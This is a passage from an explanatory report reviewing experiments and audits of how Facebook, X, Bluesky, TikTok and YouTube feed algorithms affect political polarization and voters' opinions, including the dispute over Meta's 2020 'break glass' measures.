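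A later study from the project looked at political advertising. According to a Cato Institute summary, $1,000 of extra spending on Facebook and Instagram gained a party at most 30 net votes, including at most 8.7 from people who would not otherwise have voted. Earlier research had estimated that television advertising gained about 6 votes per $1,000. Advertising on the platforms might therefore have been worth buying even though its overall effect on the election was minimal.

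### The dispute over emergency measures

Around the 2020 election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook that its staff called "break glass" measures. Many were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that these changes overlapped with the experiment on chronological feeds. The control group therefore did not see Facebook's ordinary feed for part of the study, and the experiment's original paper did not mention the changes.

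*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of these measures, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. For example, Facebook lowered the ranking of posts whose words matched claims about voter fraud. It ended that measure on 30 November 2020, brought it back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and ended it again later that month. Facebook also lowered the ranking of publishers with poor scores for news quality, and stopped recommending groups less than 21 days old.

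Using a separate set of data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sites' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% between election day and early March. Guess and colleagues had reported that the standard feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the standard feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78 without them. That is still about 22% fewer than the chronological feed, rather than 41% fewer.

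That calculation probably overstates the correction, because nearly half of the experiment took place before the election. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that the periods do not match exactly and that misinformation may have surged after the election. Such a surge would make the measures' real effect larger than 24%.

Jackson reports that the original researchers stood by their methods and results, and said they had already warned that their findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a comparison between two feeds in late 2020, but it does not answer the complaint that readers could not tell how unusual one of those feeds was.

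The dispute affects the findings about what people saw more than those about what they believed. The project's first post-election survey began on 4 November, after participants had spent nearly six weeks on their feeds, most of it before the post-election changes. But the dates of most of the measures are not public, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the experiment the measures affected. The measures also affected the experiments on reshares and like-minded sources, where Facebook's algorithm still ranked both groups' feeds.

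### How independent the research was

Before the project began, the academics arranged for Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to serve as an outside observer. He spent more than 500 hours watching meetings, and also interviewed researchers and read drafts. In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner described the partnership as "independence by permission". He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project should be a model for future partnerships.

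The academics registered their plans before seeing the data and had the final say over the analysis and the text. Meta could not block a paper because it disliked the findings. The company paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it for their work on the project. Nine of the academics on the deactivation paper disclosed other ties to Meta, such as grants, fees or shares.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". According to Wagner, however, Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it did not let the researchers invent new kinds of feed to test. They also could not work with individual users' raw data, and instead checked code and watched Meta's staff run it.

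In one case, Meta's researchers told a team that it could not have data on who was connected to whom. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said such data could have been available. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding or a reluctance to volunteer information.

Meta also influenced which results appeared first. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers early. The recommendation had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse than data combined from many sources. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly about Facebook's lack of influence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarization. Wagner and the journal *Science* thought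 Meta's interpretation went too far.

Another objection, which *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues, is that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. The experiment on like-minded sources, for example, used Facebook's software to decide who was liberal and who was conservative. The researchers checked its classifications against people's own descriptions of their politics, but outsiders still cannot easily rerun the software.

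The main problem is that Meta decided which questions researchers could ask and could change its product while they were studying it, though none of this suggests that it falsified the results. Platforms do not have to register changes to their algorithms the way academics must register an experiment's design in advance if they want others to trust it. Jackson adds that Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election.

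### What the null results rule out

The 2020 experiments are strong evidence against the popular claim that changing Facebook's ranking for a few months would make its American users much less polarized. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect that large among the kinds of people who took part. For example, on a feeling thermometer with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a change of 0.03 standard deviations is only 0.6 degrees.

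These experiments are weaker evidence about election results. The deactivation experiment could rule out effects on turnout larger than about 1.6 points, but not one as small as the 0.39-point increase from the 2010 message. The experiment on like-minded sources had a similar limit, since its designers expected to detect changes in vote choice of 1.6 points or more among likely voters.

Participants had also used Facebook before the experiments, often for years. If its feed had already shaped their political loyalties, changing the feed in the autumn of 2020 might not have undone that. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects depended on how long someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this. But nearly everyone in the sample, including those who joined late, had lived through the same decade of social media.

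Small effects might also build up. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* compares the experiments' effects on affective polarization, which were less than 0.03 standard deviations after about six weeks, with a nationwide increase of 1.1 standard deviations. If a feed added 0.03 every six weeks and none of it faded, it would produce the whole increase in under five years. The experiments were therefore too small to test whether social media contributed substantially to the increase. But persuasion usually fades, as it did in the chatbot experiments, and the analysis gives other reasons to doubt that social media was a major cause.

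The experiments also changed individual users' feeds while their friends kept the standard feed. A participant with a chronological feed still read posts by people whose own feeds the algorithm had selected. Comparing individuals can miss much of an effect that spreads between users. In the 2010 turnout experiment, about four fifths of the estimated extra votes came through friends. The 2020 experiments also could not measure how politicians adapt to the algorithm, an effect Narayanan emphasizes.

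The results may not apply to other countries, quieter political periods or Facebook as it is now. The feed has changed since 2020, as *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates. Most participants also started with an algorithmic feed, so the experiments mainly tested the effect of removing it, which may not be the reverse of the effect of introducing it.

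## Feed experiments run without the platforms

A team from European universities later ran a feed experiment on X without the company's help. The 2020 experiments with Meta had mainly removed an algorithmic feed, but this one turned the algorithm on for some users and off for others. Turning it on made people's opinions on some political issues more conservative, while turning it off had no detectable effect. Other researchers have reordered feeds themselves, using browser extensions or a platform that lets outsiders write ranking software.

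### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed called "For you" and a chronological one called "Following". For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without needing X's cooperation. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, the researchers asked them which feed they used, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two, and offered $2.50 to those who stayed on it and came back for a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the second survey.

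Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study switching in both directions. Among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, they compared those who switched to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed. Among the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed. The table gives the results for each group, with an average score in the first row and shares of people in the others.

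| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
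| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on raised the priority people gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). The share who called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and the share with a positive view of Zelensky, Ukraine's president, fell by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). Because these intervals are wide and the survey asked many questions, Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (0.04 to 0.21), which would take someone in the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile.

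Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these opinions. The estimated effect on the combined index was 0.02 standard deviations, and its reported P value implies a range of about −0.03 to 0.06. A reversal as large as 0.12 is well outside that range, so the lack of an effect is not just a result of too few participants.

Turning the algorithm on or off did not change people's partisanship or their affective polarization, meaning their dislike of the other party. People who turned it on did become more conservative about particular issues. The researchers did not measure votes.

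The table also shows that after seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm gave answers much like those of people who had used it all along. For example, 40.9% of those who switched and 41.0% of regular users had no positive view of Zelensky. This would be expected if the algorithm had already shifted its regular users' opinions before the experiment began. But regular users had not been randomly assigned to the algorithm, so they might have held those opinions anyway.

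### From the feed to the accounts people follow

To find out what the algorithm changed, the researchers paid some participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. A language model then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
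| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The algorithm more than halved the share of posts from news outlets and showed more posts from both liberal and conservative activists. It increased conservative content more than liberal content. The average participant still saw about twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, probably because 46% of the sample were Democrats and 21% were Republicans.

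The change in opinion seems to have come from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to establish this reliably. The conservative share of political posts rose less in their feeds (from 52.4% to 54.2%) than in Democrats' feeds (from 5.4% to 9.3%), so the amount of extra conservative content can't explain on its own who changed their mind. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and independents were more open to that content.

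Turning the algorithm on also changed whom people followed. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, those who turned it on became 0.18 standard deviations more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. Those who turned it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

These follows could explain why turning the algorithm off has so little effect. Suppose the algorithm shows a voter a post by an activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts, because that feed shows posts from accounts she follows. In the experiment, turning the algorithm on raised conservative accounts' share of posts in people's chronological feeds by 9.0 percentage points, or 60%, compared with people who had never switched.

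This is good evidence that the algorithm can have effects that outlast its use, but the researchers inferred this from two different groups rather than turning the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. New follows probably explain only part of the change in opinion. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 points, while opinions of Zelensky shifted by 7.4, although both estimates are imprecise. Some people may have responded to posts from accounts they didn't follow and kept their new opinions after those posts were gone.

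### Other explanations for the asymmetry

People who begin on the chronological feed have switched away from the default. In this sample they were slightly older, more likely to be white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. But they could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to it.

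This leaves two possible explanations for the results among the 76% who began on the algorithmic feed. The algorithm may have already changed their opinions in a way that turning it off did not reverse, or it may never have affected them much. Turning it off would have no effect in either case, but the algorithm would have had far more influence on the public in the first. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a feed on the day they join a platform. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that the experiment gives no information about new users.

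Compliance is a smaller concern. For most participants, the researchers relied on self-reports, and 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Among those who ran the browser extension, the researchers could see that 89% were on their assigned feed. The results were similar among participants whose compliance the researchers had observed. About 22% of participants dropped out before the final survey, and the rate was nearly the same for both feeds.

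The direction of the effect may differ at other times or in other countries. The experiment took place several months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump, and X can change its algorithm at any time. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever is engaging, and that the engaging content in that setting happened to be more conservative. In another country, the same kind of ranking could favour the left.

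### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including topics, sources and tone. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

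Participants installed a desktop browser extension. Whenever they opened X's algorithmic feed, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server before displaying them. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. It classified posts with at least four of them as hostile. The server then reordered the posts and sent them back, which took about three seconds.

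The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. Participants saw their normal feed for three days, and then the new rankings ran for seven. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. A second added hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

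The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the other party's supporters on a feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both ranges come close to zero, but the effects go in opposite directions, as one would expect if hostile posts affect people's feelings. The researchers detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans.

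Short surveys inside the feed also showed changes in mood. On a scale from 0 to 100, anger fell by about 5 points when people saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 when they saw more. These changes had disappeared by the final survey. Nobody measured feelings towards the other party again, so the changes in those feelings might also have faded within days.

Few participants seem to have known what was being tested, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought researchers wanted. About 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. Time on the site, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

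Piccardi and colleagues excluded anyone whose feed contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those they screened. In the remaining feeds, 32% of posts were political and about 11% were hostile by the researchers' definition. The effect would probably be smaller for someone who uses X mainly for football.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. Their extension altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The rest received one of five alternatives, three of which other researchers had submitted to a competition:

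- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on groups and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced some political posts with ones that did not fit the usual image of either party, such as a liberal defending a conservative position.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
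- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources with a range of political leanings, matched to the user's interests.

The researchers had planned to combine all five new rankings in their main analysis. Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The index included people's ratings of both parties' supporters and how comfortable they were having friends from each side. On the thermometer, the gap between the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees because participants felt both warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own.

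Stray and colleagues compare this 1.5-degree change with Piccardi's 2.1 degrees, but Piccardi's figure measures only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5 degrees came from participants feeling cooler towards their own party, so the comparable figure must be smaller than 1.5.

The evidence for an effect is fairly weak. The result passed the usual 5% threshold, but the researchers had registered ten main outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction, which adds some support, but less than if each ranking had its own control group. "Add News" (0.044 standard deviations) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042) were statistically significant individually, but the experiment was too small to determine whether they worked better than the others.

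Most other outcomes did not change detectably, including well-being, empathy with the other party and support for partisan violence. Even people who received extra news did no better on questions about recent events. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The effect on usage would also matter to a platform. Active time rose by about 19 seconds a day on X but fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. The team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, says that nobody knows why the platforms differed. The rise on X suggests that its existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

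However, participants' experience of the platforms worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index covering meaningful connections, useful information and upsetting content. Most of the decline came from Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Add News was also among the rankings that reduced polarization most. People may find extra political news unpleasant even if it makes them less hostile.

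About 17,000 people installed the extension, but of the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week, only 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups, so comparisons between the groups should still be fair, but people who stay for months may be unusual. The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

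The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because it would also cover phones, users who become less hostile might share less hostile material, and politicians and journalists might change what they post. This is plausible but untested. In its summary, the team also calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the experiment does not establish this. The last survey came three to four months after the new rankings began, and the effect was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week.

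### Misperceived norms on Bluesky

A feed can also change what people believe about each other. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do, and another showed them in chronological order. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and people who post constantly.

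After the election, people with the engagement-based feed saw nearly 80% more moral outrage and 57% more political posts than people with the chronological feed, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), an article from Brady's business school. People with the engagement-based feed also came to overestimate how much the people in their network disliked the other party.

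Brady had expected people who saw more toxic posts to think that others found them acceptable. Instead, they underestimated how tolerant their network was of such posts. A quote from Brady in Northwestern's press release suggests the opposite, but Kellogg Insight's detailed explanation and an independent summary of the paper, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, both report the finding as described here. Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often come with angry replies, so people who see a lot of fighting may conclude that their network disapproves of the posts that started it.

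The engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts on any feed. According to the independent summary, 5% of participants accounted for three quarters of engagement with such posts. A ranking system that learns from engagement could therefore make a small group look typical.

The diversified feed contained fewer toxic posts than the engagement-based one and gave people a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users also enjoyed Bluesky more. Kellogg Insight attributes the lower toxicity to giving extreme users less influence, since the algorithm "wasn't specifically told to moderate the content". But Northwestern says the feed was also designed to make toxic posts less likely to appear, so at least part of the reduction was probably intended.

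False beliefs about other people's hostility could affect an election, for example by making voters afraid of the other side winning, but this experiment did not test for that. Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement-based feed themselves, so it may differ from X's and Meta's.

### Leaving Facebook before the 2018 midterms

Researchers can also study a platform without its help by paying people to leave it. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020) did this in the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, two years before the deactivation experiment with Meta. They asked 2,844 Facebook users (the number given in the study's 2019 working paper) how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts, then randomly chose some of them to do it and checked that they had.

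People who left Facebook spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less about the news but were less politically polarized, and they reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and were willing to give it up again for less money.

In the 2020 experiment, by contrast, the fall in polarization was not significant. Gauthier and colleagues think deactivation may have political effects that a chronological feed lacks, because deactivation removes every post, including those from accounts people followed because the algorithm recommended them. The 2018 result fits this idea better than the 2020 result.

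### Why the results differ

The table compares these experiments with those that Meta took part in. A minus sign means less polarization.

| Platform and year | Change | Duration | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Account deactivated | 4 weeks | Political polarization | Fell |
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Account deactivated | 6 weeks | Affective polarization | About −0.03 standard deviations, not significant |
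| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Algorithmic feed to chronological | 3 months | Affective polarization | No significant change |
| Facebook, 2020 | Like-minded sources ranked lower | 3 months | Affective polarization | No significant change |
| X, 2023 | Chronological feed to algorithmic | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and current events | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X, 2023 | Algorithmic feed to chronological | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and current events | No significant change |
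| X, 2024 | Hostile posts ranked lower | 1 week | Feelings about the other party | 2.1 degrees warmer |
| X, 2024 | Hostile posts added | 1 week | Feelings about the other party | 2.5 degrees colder |
| Facebook, X and Reddit, 2024–25 | Five alternative rankings | 3 to 4 months before the last survey | Affective polarization | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Bluesky, 2024 | Engagement-based feed instead of chronological | 8 weeks | Perceived hostility towards the other party | Rose, especially after the election |

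Some of the disagreement is about statistical significance, not the size of the effect. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which counts as a positive result. The 2020 deactivation experiment found a similarly small fall of about 0.03, which counted as a null result after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes.

The direction of the change also matters. Two independent teams moved people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, on different platforms and in different years, and neither found a significant effect on political attitudes. One team worked without any company's help, so Meta's involvement is not a good explanation for the other team's null result. Only Gauthier and colleagues also moved people from a chronological feed to a platform's own algorithmic one, and they found an effect in that direction.

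This experiment also measured different things from the one with Meta. Affective polarization did not change in either, but in this experiment opinions about events in the news in the summer of 2023 did. People may have been less settled on those events than on how they felt about Republicans and Democrats. An experiment that measures only party loyalty and dislike of the other side could miss this kind of influence.

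Facebook's low share of political posts, about 7% for the typical user in 2020, may explain another part of the difference. About half the posts in Gauthier's sample from X were political. In Piccardi's sample, hostile political posts alone made up a larger share of the feed than all political posts did on Facebook.

The results also seem to depend on whether researchers target a particular kind of content. On Facebook, the chronological feed reduced uncivil posts but increased political posts and those from untrustworthy sources, and the effects of these changes may have partly cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only hostile posts and found one of the largest effects on feelings about the other party. But they also measured it after the shortest time, before it had much chance to fade, so it is hard to tell whether the targeting or the early measurement explains its size.

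All of these experiments compare individuals, so they could miss changes in how the whole network is organized. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello tried to estimate such changes in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), using a simulation fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. Their model separates what the platform shows people from whether they retweet it. When they simulated giving everyone a chronological feed, users retweeted slightly less, but their retweets covered a wider range of politicians and news outlets, and the audiences of those accounts overlapped more.

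However, the simulation keeps the posts by politicians and news outlets fixed, so it leaves out any changes they would make to suit the new feed. It also does not model people's beliefs, and more varied feeds might not change their opinions.

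## Audits of what platforms and chatbots show voters

Researchers use audits, which are outside tests of a system's output, to measure what feeds and chatbots show voters. An audit can cover many kinds of user at once and does not depend on anyone's opinion changing. Auditors have found that Twitter's ranking favoured angry posts, that TikTok showed Democratic accounts more attacks on their own party than it showed Republican accounts on theirs, and that chatbots often make mistakes about elections. They have also found that YouTube steers users towards extreme videos less than many critics expected.

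### Audit methods

Many auditors use scripted test accounts, also called sock puppets. They have an account watch videos from one political side, then record what the platform recommends. Two accounts can be identical except for the videos they watched first, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of those videos, but no test account behaves quite like a person. Auditors also need to check that the platform has picked up the intended political leaning. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes 25 such accounts. The researchers inspected each account's recommendations after training, retrained accounts whose recommendations did not look partisan enough, and excluded any that still failed.

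Other auditors ask real users to donate data. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) used a browser extension to compare people's timelines with the tweets from accounts they followed, and found that the ranking favoured emotional and toxic tweets. Donated data may cover only part of what people see. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. About 18% of the posts available from these sources were political, compared with about 7% of the typical user's feed in the 2020 Facebook experiments, although the two studies classified posts differently. A feed also includes friends' photos, so the posts available from pages and groups are a poor guide to what a user sees.

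A third method compares the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for the same user. This separates the effect of ranking from the user's choice of whom to follow, though not completely, because the algorithm also influences whom people follow.

Auditors usually test chatbots by asking a fixed set of questions repeatedly, because a chatbot's answer to the same question can change from one day to the next. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily during the 2024 US campaign and collected more than 16 million answers.

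### Amplification on Twitter

Auditors often express the effect of ranking as amplification:

amplification = (reach with the algorithm ÷ reach without it) − 1

Reach is the share of users who see at least one post from a given source. Suppose 10% of users with a chronological feed see a party's posts on a given day, compared with 15% of users with an algorithmic feed. The amplification is 0.15 ÷ 0.10 − 1 = 0.5, or 50%. A value of zero means the algorithm does not change reach, and a negative value means it reduces reach.

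The best-known use of this measure came from inside Twitter. When the company introduced algorithmic ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) compared this group with users of the algorithmic feed, using tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. In six countries, the algorithm amplified the largest mainstream right-wing party more than its left-wing counterpart. In the seventh, Germany, there was no significant difference. Amplification in Canada was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour.

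The same data showed no significant link between individual politicians' party and how much the algorithm amplified them. Parties can differ in amplification even when their politicians do not, because politicians' audiences can overlap. Suppose two parties have two politicians each, and the algorithm doubles every politician's audience from 10 people to 20. In the first party, the same 10 people saw both politicians on the chronological feed, but the algorithm shows them to two separate groups of 20. The party's reach rises from 10 to 40, an amplification of 300%. In the second party, the politicians had separate audiences of 10, but the algorithm shows both to the same 20 people. The party's reach stays at 20, an amplification of 0%. The advantage of right-wing parties therefore does not mean that the algorithm scored each right-wing politician's tweets more highly.

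Huszár and colleagues also found that Twitter's algorithm generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. They could not determine why it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The control group was not fully isolated from the algorithm because its members saw retweets from users of the algorithmic feed, so the study probably underestimated the differences. The results describe Twitter in 2020, before Elon Musk bought it and the company changed its ranking.

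### Divisive posts and what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of whether people were glad to see particular posts, which reach does not indicate. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets from each person's algorithmic feed and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one.

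| Participants' ratings | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. This is direct evidence of the gap between engagement and considered preferences that Kleinberg and colleagues modeled. Internal tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm, so a company looking only at usage would have missed their dissatisfaction with political content.

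Milli and colleagues then built a feed from the ten tweets that each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because it left out tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore make feeds both calmer and more one-sided. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform with thousands might find civil posts by opponents that people would welcome.

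### Partisan skew on TikTok in 2024

TikTok users have less control over what they see than Twitter users did, because TikTok's "For You" feed relies little on whom they follow. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) audited this feed from 30 April to 11 November 2024 for *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*. Each week they set up 21 new accounts on 21 phones, with locations disguised as New York, Texas or Georgia. Some accounts first spent a day watching up to 400 videos from Democratic channels, and others did the same with Republican channels. A few in Georgia skipped this step. Every account then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended.

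Of 567 attempts, 323 produced enough data. The accounts received 284,093 recommendations. The researchers could obtain English transcripts for about 26% of these, and three language models classified them by majority vote. Both kinds of partisan account mostly saw videos that favoured their own side, but Republican accounts got about 11.5% more of these than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts got about 7.5% more videos that favoured the other side. These figures appear to be differences in percentage points, because in relative terms the second gap is much larger, as the paper's breakdown shows:

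| Type of video | Share for Democratic accounts | Share for Republican accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the account's own party | 14.2% | 5.8% |
| Support for the other party | 2.9% | 2.3% |

Nearly all of the gap came from attacks on Democrats. The videos from the other side that Democratic accounts received focused on subjects such as immigration, crime and foreign policy.

The researchers also surveyed 1,008 TikTok users, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that their feeds had shifted towards their own party. The survey supports the audit only weakly. The sample was not representative, and the questions covered the 12 months after March 2024, so the answers may have reflected Trump's victory.

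The accounts were also only a week old and posed as people aged 22 to 24. A longer history might increase or reduce the skew. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* adds that the team's earlier audit of YouTube found a leftward skew in the United States. That makes it less likely that the team's methods always produce a Republican skew.

### Separating YouTube's recommendations from its users' choices

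If a test account follows recommendations and ends up watching extreme videos, that does not prove the recommendations are responsible, because a real person with the same viewing history might have chosen even more extreme videos. To measure the recommendations' effect, researchers need to know what that person would have watched without following them.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, estimated the recommender's effect from the browsing records of real Americans. They chose 125 users, most of whom watched far-right channels to some degree, and took a run of 120 videos from each user's history. Four bots watched the first 60, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the user's next 60 videos. The others followed fixed rules: one always took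 the top recommendation in the list beside the video, one chose at random from that list, and one chose at random from the homepage.

The researchers subtracted the average partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the user's videos. If the user's videos scored 0.20 on a scale where zero is neutral, and the bot's scored 0.08, the difference of 0.12 would represent the user's preference for partisan videos beyond what YouTube recommended. A negative difference would have meant that the recommendations were more partisan than the user's choices.

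On average, the difference was positive for all three rules. It was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos and small for people who watched mainly centrist news. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the list beside the video within about 30 views, but stayed on the homepage longer.

These results are good evidence against the claim that YouTube's algorithm routinely pulls people towards extremes, at least since the company changed it in 2019. But they may exaggerate its moderating effect, because the researchers classified users by all 120 videos, including the second 60, which served as the comparison. Users in the heaviest far-right group were therefore likely to have watched many far-right videos in the second half, while the bots' recommendations depended only on the first. Some of the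 videos treated as users' own choices may also have come from earlier recommendations. The study did not test whether the algorithm favours one party, which it could do even while making everyone's viewing more moderate.

### What can cause a skew

A platform can show more content from one party for several reasons, and only some of them involve a decision by the company.

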